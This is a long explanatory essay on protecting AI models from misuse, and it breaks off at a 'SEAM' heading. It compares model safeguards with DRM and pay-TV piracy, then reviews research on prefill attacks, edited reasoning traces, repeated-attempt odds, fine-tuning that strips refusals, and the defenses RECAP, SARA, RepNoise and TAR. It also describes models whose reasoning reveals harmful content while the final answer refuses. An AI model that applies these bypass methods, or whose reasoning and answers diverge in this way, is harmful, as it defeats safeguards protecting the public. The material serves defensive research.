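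The American broadcaster DirecTV fought pirates this way for years. By late 2000, thousands of hacked cards from one generation were in use. Some pirates had made their cards read-only to protect them from the company's countermeasures. DirecTV responded by adding data to the genuine cards a few bytes at a time and reprogramming the receivers to reject any card without it, so pirates had to accept each addition to keep watching. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) reports that after 63 updates the pieces formed a program, which DirecTV used one Sunday in January 2001 to disable the hacked cards permanently. The Los Angeles Business Journal put the number of disabled cards in the hundreds of thousands.

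It didn't end the piracy. Pirates who used a PC to imitate a card were reportedly unaffected, and Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* soon described workarounds for the damaged cards. DirecTV's spokesman called such measures "a short-term solution". The company later replaced all of the more than 15 million cards in use with a fourth generation of cards. Each card cost less than $10, but postage, printing and customer service brought the total to "several tens of millions of dollars", an executive said in Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*.

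Giving customers different keys can make such a replacement much smaller. Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* proposed a pool of 300 keys arranged in ten rows of 30, with each card holding one random key from every row. Suppose pirates open 20 cards and extract all their keys. The chance that they have any particular key is 1 − (29/30)²⁰, or about 49 percent. The broadcaster can still reach a genuine card using any of its keys that the pirates lack, so the card becomes useless only if they have all ten. The chance of that is about 0.49¹⁰, or 0.08 percent, so a company with ten million cards would have to replace about 8,000.

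This works only against people who copy keys out of cards. A subscriber with a genuine card can instead share the short codes it produces every few seconds to unscramble the picture. The Conversation describes groups of tens or hundreds of viewers sharing one subscription this way.

Kuhn concluded that pirates will reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they expect to make a million dollars from it, so designers should plan how to recover before the first break. Disguising the software on the card delayed the pirates by only a few days. The Xbox One held out far longer, though its chip was much newer and pirating its games was probably a less attractive business.

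### What the customer did not have

These companies withheld different things from their customers. Microsoft kept its keys secret inside a chip that almost nobody could open. Game companies kept control over who may play and what each player's computer receives, because their own servers decide both. Broadcasters mainly kept the ability to change their keys, so pirates lost the picture unless they obtained the new ones.

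Of the three, a secret held on the customer's own hardware was the least secure. Pirates broke into the smart cards, and Gaasedelen eventually broke into the Xbox. Decisions and repairs lasted better because customers had to keep coming back for the next match or broadcast. The owner of a decrypted film needs nothing more from the studio. Someone who has downloaded an AI model is in the same position, because the file keeps working whatever its developer does later.

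*Copyright and DRM* draws a similar lesson from decades of software protection. People with debugging tools removed the checks from almost every program unless the vendor kept some critical code somewhere they could not copy it, such as on a server.

### Keeping part of an AI model out of reach

AI developers can do the same in at least four ways. Each one denies the attacker full control, so these are alternatives to releasing an open-weight model and do not strengthen the safeguards inside one.

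**Serving the model over a network.** Anderson suggested in 2008 that software as a service might be "the ultimate copyright protection", because customers cannot buy the program, keep an old version or use it offline. Users of a hosted model face the same limits and must also send their data to the provider, which a hospital might reasonably refuse to do with patient records.

Hosting protects the weights much better than it prevents harmful answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer, a small part of the model, from each of two older OpenAI models through the public interface for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). Harmful answers are easier to get, as the 2025 competition to exploit AI products showed. A game server can withhold an opponent's position, but it has to show him when he steps into view. Similarly, a provider can withhold the weights,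 but it has to send answers to users, who can copy them and pass them on.

Hiding the reasoning trace applies the same principle as server authority in online games. Users cannot edit a trace that never reaches them in readable form. However, honest users lose a way to check how the model reached an answer and to correct a mistake halfway through.

Hiding a model's reasoning does not stop anyone from trying different questions. Outsiders can't easily measure how much it adds to safety on its own, because providers usually combine it with filters, and outsiders can't tell which measure blocked a request. Hiding the reasoning is also impossible with downloaded weights, because the user's own machine generates the trace and must hold it in a readable form.

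**Releasing part of the weights.** A developer could publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on its own server. The published layers would be useless alone, and the developer could refuse to complete a calculation for a banned user. Some expensive software once used a similar method. The customer plugged in a small device that performed an essential part of the calculation, so deleting the program's checks was not enough to make it work without the device.

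The arrangement is slow because every token has to pass through all the layers. If each exchange with the server took a twentieth of a second, a reasoning trace of 2,000 tokens would need 100 seconds for the network alone. Users also could not work offline or retrain the whole model.

An attacker might train a substitute for the missing layers, and the published layers give him a good start. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) tested schemes that shield part of a neural network inside protected hardware and found them less safe than commonly believed. Withholding more of the model makes a substitute harder to train, but it also brings the arrangement closer to ordinary hosting.

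**Running encrypted weights in attested hardware.** The customer has the complete model on his own premises but cannot read it because the weights are encrypted. The processor uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a statement of exactly which software it is running, a step called attestation. If the developer's server accepts the statement, it releases the key that decrypts the weights inside the protected part of the processor. The approved software can include filters, which the owner cannot remove without failing the check. The customer's data can stay in the building, which makes this attractive to the hospital.

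Protected hardware requires the customer to have particular processors, and he can neither inspect nor retrain the model unless the approved software allows it. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) includes such hardware among the four main defenses for online games. Collins and colleagues found that the anti-cheat systems they studied do not use it because it would restrict who can play. An AI developer with a few hundred business customers could more easily require it.

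This approach has the same weakness as the Xbox One, because the secret is on the attacker's property. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD server processors, including in some cases the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with a signing key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one and use it to request the weights.

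Microsoft could accept a target of $600 because each attacker would gain only some free games on one console. The weights of a frontier model are worth far more, and only one attacker needs to succeed. The developer could stop sending keys to the compromised processor, but the attacker would already have the decrypted file, and anyone he shared it with would have an open-weight model.

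## Whether refusal survives reasoning written by the attacker

An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can try to get past its refusals without changing its weights, by writing or editing part of its reasoning trace. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* reports that supplying a model's first words works on all the major open-weight models. Some developers have trained small reasoning models to recover from such openings about 98 percent of the time. When the attacker can read everything the model writes and try as often as he likes, this large improvement protects less than it appears to.

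### Refusal in the first few words

Refusal training mostly changes how a model begins its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B, two small open-weight models that answer without a reasoning trace. Llama began 96.1 percent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

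Starting an answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" is usually enough to make the rest of it harmless, even in a model that has had no refusal training. The base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had only been pre-trained, gave harmful answers to 68.6 and 85.4 percent of the instructions. When the researchers started each answer with those words, the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. People who write those words rarely go on to comply with the request, and a base model learns this from ordinary text. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers.

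To find out whether refusal training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed both versions of each model a set of finished harmful answers. At every position they compared the probabilities that the two versions gave for the next token, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ P(token) × ln [P(token) / Q(token)]

P is the trained model's probability, Q is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the trained model starts with a refusal 96 percent of the time and the base model 4 percent of the time. Counting only these two outcomes, the divergence is 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.04) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.96), or about 2.9. If both models give the same probabilities twenty tokens later, the divergence there is zero. The real models came close to this pattern, with a large divergence over the first few tokens and a much smaller one after that.

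For the earlier model that refuses to reveal the Budapest Gambit, the probability of giving the moves is the probability of a helpful first word multiplied by the probability of the rest given that word. Refusal training can push the first probability almost to zero and leave the second close to one. The model then almost never reveals the gambit on its own, but a user who supplies the first word is likely to get the rest. When the researchers gave Llama the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases, and with 40 tokens the rate rose to 57.0 percent.

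Qi and colleagues then tried to train the model to refuse even after it had started a harmful answer. They wrote 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and a refusal. The harmful beginning was 1 to 100 tokens long half of the time and omitted the other half. They mixed these examples with ordinary requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its helpfulness. After this training, Llama continued a five-token harmful opening in 2.8 percent of cases and a 40-token one in 4.5 percent. Its score on a general helpfulness test fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

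Later methods have improved on this. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training method suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, and the resulting models resisted harmful openings better.

### Why ordinary training stops there

Qi and colleagues offered two explanations for shallow refusals. People who write example refusals for a model to imitate don't start them with half of a harmful answer. When developers instead reward a model for its own responses, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

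Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned the second explanation into a proof. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for the kinds of answers people prefer.) Suppose a judge gives every complete answer a harm score from 0 to 1, and let h(t) be the score one would expect after seeing the first t tokens. In the chess case, h might be 0.5 before the model begins, 0 once it has written "Sorry" and 1 once it has written "Certainly". Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers expected harm. Young showed that token t contributes to this movement only through the average of

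Cov [ h(t), ∇ log P(token t | earlier tokens) ]

The covariance measures whether h(t) varies together with the direction in which the weights would have to move to make a token more likely. If the model will reveal the gambit whichever token comes next, h(t) is the same for every choice, so the covariance is zero and that position gives no training signal. Young calls the point at which the harm is settled the "harm horizon". Beyond it, more data or longer training has no effect unless the developer also changes what the training rewards.

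Real answers rarely settle the matter so cleanly. For those cases, Young proved a weaker result, that the signal shrinks as a token's influence on the expected harm shrinks. The proof also differs from practice because a model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first word can change how it handles the fiftieth. Young acknowledges that the theorem shows where training applies pressure, not where behavior changes. The measurements on Llama and Gemma suggest that the two largely coincide, at least in those models.

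Young's remedy is to penalize the model whenever it fails to turn back after a harmful opening, which gives a formal justification for recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. Beyond the harm horizon, the effect of an ideal penalty of strength β is simple:

ln [p / (1 − p)] = ln [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + β

Here p₀ is the probability that the base model's next token begins a recovery, and p is the same probability after training. If p₀ is 1 percent, a penalty of 5 raises p to 60 percent and a penalty of 8.5 raises it to 98 percent.

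Young's robustness guarantee, derived from this formula, holds only for openings of the kind used in training, and only if the base model has at least a minimum chance of recovering from them. But an attacker chooses his own openings, and if he finds one from which the base model would recover only once in a million times, the same penalty of 8.5 raises the chance of recovery to just half a percent. The formula also assumes that training can freely adjust the probabilities at each position, and Young leaves open whether a real model has the capacity to do this for every harmful opening.

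### Whether a model can tell who wrote its reasoning

At each step, a model computes the probability of each possible next token given the request and the text so far. It receives that text as a list of token numbers, which doesn't record who chose them. Anthropic's check for altered reasoning runs in software separate from the model, and an attacker with their own copy of a model would leave that software out.

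The wording could still reveal that the model did not write the reasoning. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain five open-weight models were about the next token while they processed answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was less uncertain with its own answers than with those of any other model. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest in those with about 70 billion. In a small set of tests, Llama-3.1-70B could also report that someone else had begun its answer (a prefill), for instance when it was asked to choose a food to write about and the answer already discussed haggis. G. and Lindsey suggest using this signal to defend against prefills.

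The most impressive detection of inserted text so far comes from a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they would choose independent video games or blockbusters, then inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 denied writing between 9 and 35 percent of the inserted passages, depending on their position, and never denied writing its own text. With more elaborate questioning, it identified 95 percent of the inserted reasoning.

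A defense works only if the model acts on what it detects, and Wang and colleagues found that detecting and acting are largely separate abilities. Across all the models and tests, how often a model detected inserted text barely correlated (0.08) with how often it returned to its own opinion. Claude often changed course without reporting anything unusual, and it sometimes identified the foreign text and went along with it anyway. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, disowned almost everything in a set of coding transcripts, including most of its own successful work, and a model that behaved this way could not continue an honest user's conversation.

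Large open-weight reasoning models are poor at detecting edits to their traces. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on difficult science, humanities and mathematics questions. They altered half of the traces and warned the models about possible tampering. The models' accuracy at detecting the changes was usually only a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing. In most of the science and general-knowledge tests, they could not reliably tell that the second half of their reasoning was missing. Without the warning, they did no better than chance.

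The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own traces than to another model's, so they were probably reacting to odd reasoning rather than recognizing their own style. When Napa and colleagues told the models that an irrelevant step had been inserted and asked where, the models found it between 42.5 and 89.5 percent of the time. They almost never located a paraphrased or deleted step. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has no reason to insert an irrelevant step, so the results for paraphrased and deleted steps are the better guide. Napa and colleagues caution that newer models might do better.

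Models might detect harmful text more easily than an altered physics problem, because their training covers harm. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested this with ten open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and 1,085 harmful requests. They supplied the opening of each answer, let the model finish, and then asked it whether the answer was intended or accidental. Where the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models labeled the answer as intended in 25.3 percent of cases on average. Qwen3-14B, which best distinguished its own answers from manipulated ones, still labeled 12.7 percent of the manipulated answers as intended.

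The models' answers depended heavily on the question. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not it was true. Models that disowned a harmful answer usually cited policy or safety, or said they had not intended it, so they may have been reacting to the content rather than remembering what they had planned to write. Further tests supported this explanation. After the researchers disabled the refusal mechanism in six of the models, all six claimed manipulated answers about as often as their own. An attacker who removes a model's refusals is therefore likely to remove most of its ability to tell manipulated answers from its own.

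Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine models to give correct reports. The training worked for the question it used, but it did not carry over to the question about tampering. It also made most of the models more likely to continue a harmful opening. For one version of Gemma, the success rate of such openings rose by 28.6 percentage points. Their explanation is that the model uses the same weights to continue an answer and to report on it afterwards, so training one ability changes the other.

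Even an accurate report would come too late, because the attacker would already have the answer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that a separate program screen the model's output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) proposes using the model's internal state. It finds that this state still carries a signal of harm deep into a response, and that inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn makes the signal easy to read. Both precautions are sensible for a company that hosts a model, but an attacker with the weights can skip them.

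### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

A model could recover from reasoning written by an attacker without knowing who wrote it, by recognizing partway through that the plan is harmful and stopping. Reasoning models seem well suited to this, since they often correct their own mistakes in mathematics.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early attempt to use reasoning for safety. Older methods used written safety rules only to label good and bad answers, so a model had to infer the rules from the labels. OpenAI instead taught its o-series reasoning models the text of the rules. It began with a model trained only to be helpful, gave it the relevant rules with each request, and collected reasoning traces that referred to them. It then removed the rules from the requests and fine-tuned the model on the requests and traces, so that it learned to recall the rules without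 seeing them. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which a second model with access to the rules scored the answers.

OpenAI reported that o1 refused more harmful requests and answered more harmless ones than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. In one example, a user encoded a question about evading the police. The model decoded it in its reasoning trace, identified the trick and refused. But o1 was a hosted model that wrote its own reasoning, so these results don't show what happens when someone else writes it.

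Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, applied a version of the method to six small open-weight models, using traces from seven reasoning models of various sizes. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang traced these to the original models' behavior. They proposed generating eight answers to each request and choosing the one least like the original model's, which reduced successful attacks by about 28 to 35 percent on average. An attacker can instead generate eight answers and keep the least safe one.

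### Training on flawed reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested whether a reasoning model recovers from bad reasoning it didn't write. They used five models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, and Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-4B. Each model responded to 313 harmful requests. In one test, the models reasoned normally. In the other two, they continued from the first 200 words of a reasoning trace, written by the least safe DeepSeek model in one test and the safest in the other. GPT-4o judged the final answers.

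| Model | Own reasoning: safe answers | After 200 words from the least safe model | After 200 words from the safest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 1.5B (least safe) | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B (safest) | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-4B | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

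The safest DeepSeek model had the largest drop, with its share of safe answers falling by half. Peng and colleagues report that good reasoning, by contrast, raised the scores of the four less safe DeepSeek models by an average of 91.7 percent, although much of that average comes from the smallest model, whose score more than tripled. The four models' mean score rose from about 44 to 64 percent. Qwen3-4B was less safe with either opening than with its own reasoning.

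The researchers concluded that these models follow whatever reasoning they are given, and that developers had never trained them to do otherwise. Their training method, RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), starts the model off with bad reasoning. For a harmful request, the opening comes from a model that reasons toward helping. For a harmless request that sounds dangerous, it comes from an overcautious model that reasons toward refusing. The model gets a low reward if it follows either opening to its conclusion, so it has to learn to reject bad reasoning.

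The training is a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each request, and a judge gives every final answer a reward R. The training program then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the others:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose six of eight attempts refuse a harmful request and earn 1, while two comply and earn 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each refusal gets an A of about +0.58 and each harmful answer −1.73. The program adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over all the tokens the model wrote:

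min [ r × A, clip(r, 1 − a, 1 + b) × A ]

Here r is the token's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps r between two limits set by a and b, to limit how much one batch of attempts can change the model. The program discards a request if all the attempts at it fail completely or all do well, since there is nothing to learn from comparing them.

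RECAP's main change to this established method is to leave the borrowed words of the bad opening out of the calculation, so the model is rewarded or penalized only for what it writes next. In Young's terms, this provides a training signal at positions that ordinary reinforcement learning would almost never reach.

Peng and colleagues trained models on 5,000 requests: 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless but easily mistaken for harmful, and 3,000 mathematics problems. They gave a flawed 500-word opening to about half of the first two groups combined, but to none of the mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same requests without flawed openings. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model were as follows.

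| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: safe answers | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same, with flawed reasoning supplied | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests): safe answers | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| XSTest (harmless requests that sound harmful): helpfulness score | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Mathematics problems solved (MATH-500) | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

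Ordinary reinforcement learning helped a lot, even against flawed reasoning, but about one answer in five was still unsafe. RECAP reduced this to about one in 77, without the increase in refusals of harmless requests that safety training usually causes. Total response length stayed about the same. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by similar amounts when given flawed reasoning.

The model became less safe when the researchers gave every harmful request a flawed opening than when only some requests had one, apparently because it no longer learned to start reasoning safely by itself. Openings of 700 words also worked less well than openings of 500. Safe openings were worse than none, since the model could get its reward by continuing them without correcting anything. The flawed openings could come from a different model family, as a small Llama model's reasoning trained a Qwen model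 almost as well as another Qwen model's did.

### Attacks designed with RECAP in mind

Peng and colleagues also tested two kinds of trace editing meant to defeat the habit they had trained. In one test, they replaced the whole reasoning trace, so the model had to answer without a chance to reconsider. The two RECAP models gave safe answers 98.1 and 96.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.3 and 73.5 percent after ordinary training. In the other test, they let the model recover, told it to start over and inserted the flawed reasoning again. Over three rounds, the share of safe answers fell only from 98.7 to 97.4 percent with RECAP, compared with a drop from 79.2 to 69.7 percent with ordinary training.

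RECAP also helped against five kinds of disguised or specially optimized requests that were not used in the model's training, but 12 to 21 percent of these requests still produced unsafe answers.

These are strong results for a safeguard inside the weights, but they cover only part of what an attacker with full control can do. The largest model Peng and colleagues trained had 14 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as gpt-oss-120b. In the main tests, the flawed reasoning came from a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model, and nobody refined it to work against the RECAP model in particular. The attacks also did not change the weights. Qi and colleagues found that their deeper refusals remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, and RECAP's main experiments give no reason to expect RECAP to hold up better.

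### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

RECAP rewards only the final answer. That may be enough for a provider who hides the reasoning trace, but someone running the model themselves can read the trace. If the chess model reasons, "In the Budapest Gambit, Black pushes the king's pawn two squares on the second move, but I'm not supposed to reveal this," and then declines, a judge who looked only at the answer would count this as a successful refusal.

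In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured how often the trace and the answer disagree. They counted a trace as safe if the model recognized the harm and turned away from it in at least one sentence, or if a separate model judged the whole trace harmless. Supplying flawed reasoning made disagreement much more common. With Google's Gemma 4 8B, it rose from 5.8 to 37.4 percent of responses to harmful requests, while 97.4 percent of the final answers remained safe. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the trace and the answer disagreed in only 1.6 percent of the responses.

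The researchers then used RECAP to train DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 requests they chose. When they supplied flawed reasoning, 99.4 percent of the model's answers were safe, but only 57.8 percent of its traces contained a sentence recognizing the harm and turning away from it. The trace and the answer differed in safety in 29.1 percent of cases. Since very few answers were unsafe, nearly all of these cases must have been unsafe traces followed by safe answers.

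Zhou and colleagues' alternative, SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), also rewards the trace. For a harmful request, the reward is

R = ½ × trace safety × (1 − k/N) + ½ × answer safety

where N is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the number that come before the model first recognizes the harm and turns away. If this happens after 5 of 20 sentences, the trace has a safety score of 0.8 and the answer is perfectly safe, the reward is ½ × 0.8 × 0.75 + ½ × 1, or 0.8. The model earns more by turning back sooner.

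SARA raised the share of traces that recognized the harm from 57.8 to 75.1 percent and halved the disagreement to 14.7 percent. Of its final answers, 97.4 percent were safe, slightly fewer than RECAP's. RECAP might be the better choice for a hosted model with hidden reasoning. The developer of an open-weight model has more reason to choose SARA, since users see both the reasoning and the final answer.

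An unsafe trace may not help an attacker. It may contain only a vague intention to comply, or repeat what the attacker already wrote in the prefill. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much practical help the traces contained. Still, an evaluation that ignores the trace can miss information the model has already revealed.

### Two hundred attempts

Suppose a model recovers from flawed reasoning 98 percent of the time, about as often as the RECAP models did, and an attacker tries the same request 200 times. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the model recovers every time is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 percent. The probability that it fails at least once is

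1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent

The attacker would have an even chance of succeeding after about 35 attempts. If each attempt takes 2,000 tokens and his machine produces 100 tokens a second, all 200 take a little over an hour. Because he runs the model on his own machine, nobody will notice the attempts and stop him.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that repeated attempts are independent. A score of 98.1 percent on 313 requests means that about six answers were unsafe. The model might have a 2 percent chance of failing on every request, in which case repetition would eventually work on any of them, or it might always fail on the same six requests and never on the others, in which case repetition would not help. The truth is probably somewhere in between. When Pathmanathan and Huang retried the requests on which their models had failed, many produced safe answers more than half of the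 time, so chance clearly plays a part. An attacker can also vary the wording and the prefill between attempts, which makes a run of identical results less likely.

Better training would help, but only if the improvement were large. A model that recovers 99.9 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of failing at least once in 200 attempts, and an 86 percent chance in 2,000. The attacker also has to recognize a useful answer. A refusal is easy to spot, but someone without expertise may not be able to tell a correct procedure from a plausible mistake. The tests count any unsafe answer as a failure, whether or not it would work.

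Once an attacker finds an opening for the model's reasoning that often works, other people only have to paste it into their own copies of the model, because all the copies have the same weights.

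## Training models to resist fine-tuning

RECAP and similar methods teach a model to recover from bad reasoning, but an attacker who can change the weights can remove that habit with further training. Other researchers have therefore tried to make the attacker's training fail. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen such defenses, twelve of them published since 2025, and divides them into two groups. Anchoring defenses try to keep fine-tuning from making the model harmful. Self-destruction defenses let the model become harmful but make its general ability collapse as it does.

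### Why harmless fine-tuning erodes refusal

The chess club that accidentally weakened its model's refusals had trained it on annotated games, which contain nothing about refusing. Refusal also seems to depend on only a small part of the model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a particular 3 percent of a model's weights destroyed its safety training, while removing a random 3 percent made almost no difference. Training for an unrelated purpose should therefore nearly always miss that part. Suppose a model has n weights, and refusal is sensitive to changes in d directions. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, about d/n of the squared movement would be in those sensitive directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in eight million.

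In practice, harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, sometimes within a few steps. Springer and colleagues explain this by the way training changes direction as it goes along. Suppose x is how far the weights have moved toward livelier chess commentary, and y is how far they have moved in a direction that affects refusals. At first, training pushes only along x. But the further x goes, the more the commentary would also gain from a small change in y, so training starts to push along y with a strength of c times x. If x grows steadily with training time t, then

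y ≈ ½ c t²

damage to refusals ≈ ½ λ y² = ⅛ λ c² t⁴

where λ measures how sensitive refusals are to movement along y. With c at 0.1 and λ at 100, the damage is 0.008 at time 0.5, 0.125 at time 1 and 2 at time 2. Each doubling of the training time multiplies it by 16. This could explain why some models seem unaffected for a while and then suddenly stop refusing. It would also explain why some precautions fail. A developer might measure the sensitive directions once and block all movement along them, but those directions shift during training, so the measurement goes out of date.

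Springer and colleagues' proof that the damage is inevitable covers only the early part of training and assumes that the link c exists. They could not measure this link directly in the two small models they tested, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, because doing so would take too much computation. Instead, they fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, ranging from mathematics problems to bad medical advice and openly harmful answers. Every dataset made both models more harmful. The amount of movement in the sensitive directions separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones when the researchers trained all the weights, but not when they trained only a small set of added weights. The experiments support the idea of a small sensitive region, but they do not test whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

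Another explanation is that a few training examples happen to conflict directly with the safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that such examples are enough to cause the collapse, but that it also happens without them, so a club could not protect itself just by screening its games. According to this paper, harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal recognition of harm intact but disrupts the late layers that turn this recognition into a refusal. The chess model would still recognize the Budapest Gambit as off limits but explain it anyway.

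### RepNoise

If refusal is so easy to disconnect, a developer might do better to damage the knowledge behind it. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried this with a method they call RepNoise. Each layer of a model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers, the text's internal representation, and later layers work from those numbers. RepNoise trains the model until harmful text produces representations that resemble random noise. The training lowers the quantity

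L(harmless text) − α L(harmful text) + β KL [ p(z | harmful text) ‖ N(0, I) ]

L is the model's prediction error. The first term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, and the second, because of its minus sign, makes it bad at predicting harmful answers. The third term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to pull the representations z of harmful text toward Gaussian noise, N(0, I). The developer chooses α and β to balance the three aims. In the chess case, a page about the Budapest Gambit would produce the same noise inside the model as any other forbidden page, and further training on an opening manual would have little useful structure to build on.

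Rosati and colleagues attribute the method's success to removing harmful information from all the layers rather than just the last few. They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat and, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) summarize in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, claimed that the model still refused more than 90 percent of the harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. The claim covered only fine-tuning, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could break the defense. The method was also hard to get right. *Representation Noising* reports that the number of training examples made a major difference, and that training on them several times produced a model that was easy to attack.

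### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which, unlike RepNoise, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this safeguard is much like RepNoise, which pushes the representations of hazardous text toward random vectors. Training then runs in two nested loops.

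1. In the inner loop, the program plays the attacker. It copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text.
2. In the outer loop, the program plays the defender. It checks what the copy has recovered and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.

The program repeats this with many different attacks. Written as a formula, it looks for the weights θ that minimize

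λ₁ × average of L_TR( attack(θ) ) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

L_TR penalizes any success by the simulated attacker, and L_retain penalizes the loss of ordinary abilities. Finding the best adjustment exactly would require tracing how each original weight affects every step of the attack, which takes too much computation. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, attack(θ) = θ + δ, and applies to the original model the adjustment that would have thwarted the attacker in the attacked copy.

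Tamirisa and colleagues first rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. The model learned to raise the error sharply during the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker quickly recovered afterward. They then rewarded uncertainty, measured by the entropy −Σ p ln p of the model's predictions. For four possible tokens, entropy is 1.39 if all are equally likely and only 0.17 if one has a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each. With this reward, the defense eventually held throughout each simulated attack.

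The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions ask for related expert knowledge rather than for the dangerous details themselves, and random guessing scores 25 percent. The current version of the paper reports these averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks:

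| Field | Undefended model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the same biosecurity attacks, models with older defenses scored between 61 and 66 percent. TAR's protection lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss that would affect every honest user. A version of TAR that protected refusals did much less well. After fine-tuning, 63.9 percent of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR resisted some kinds of fine-tuning poorly, including a popular kind that takes little compute because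 it trains only a small set of added weights.

### SEAM

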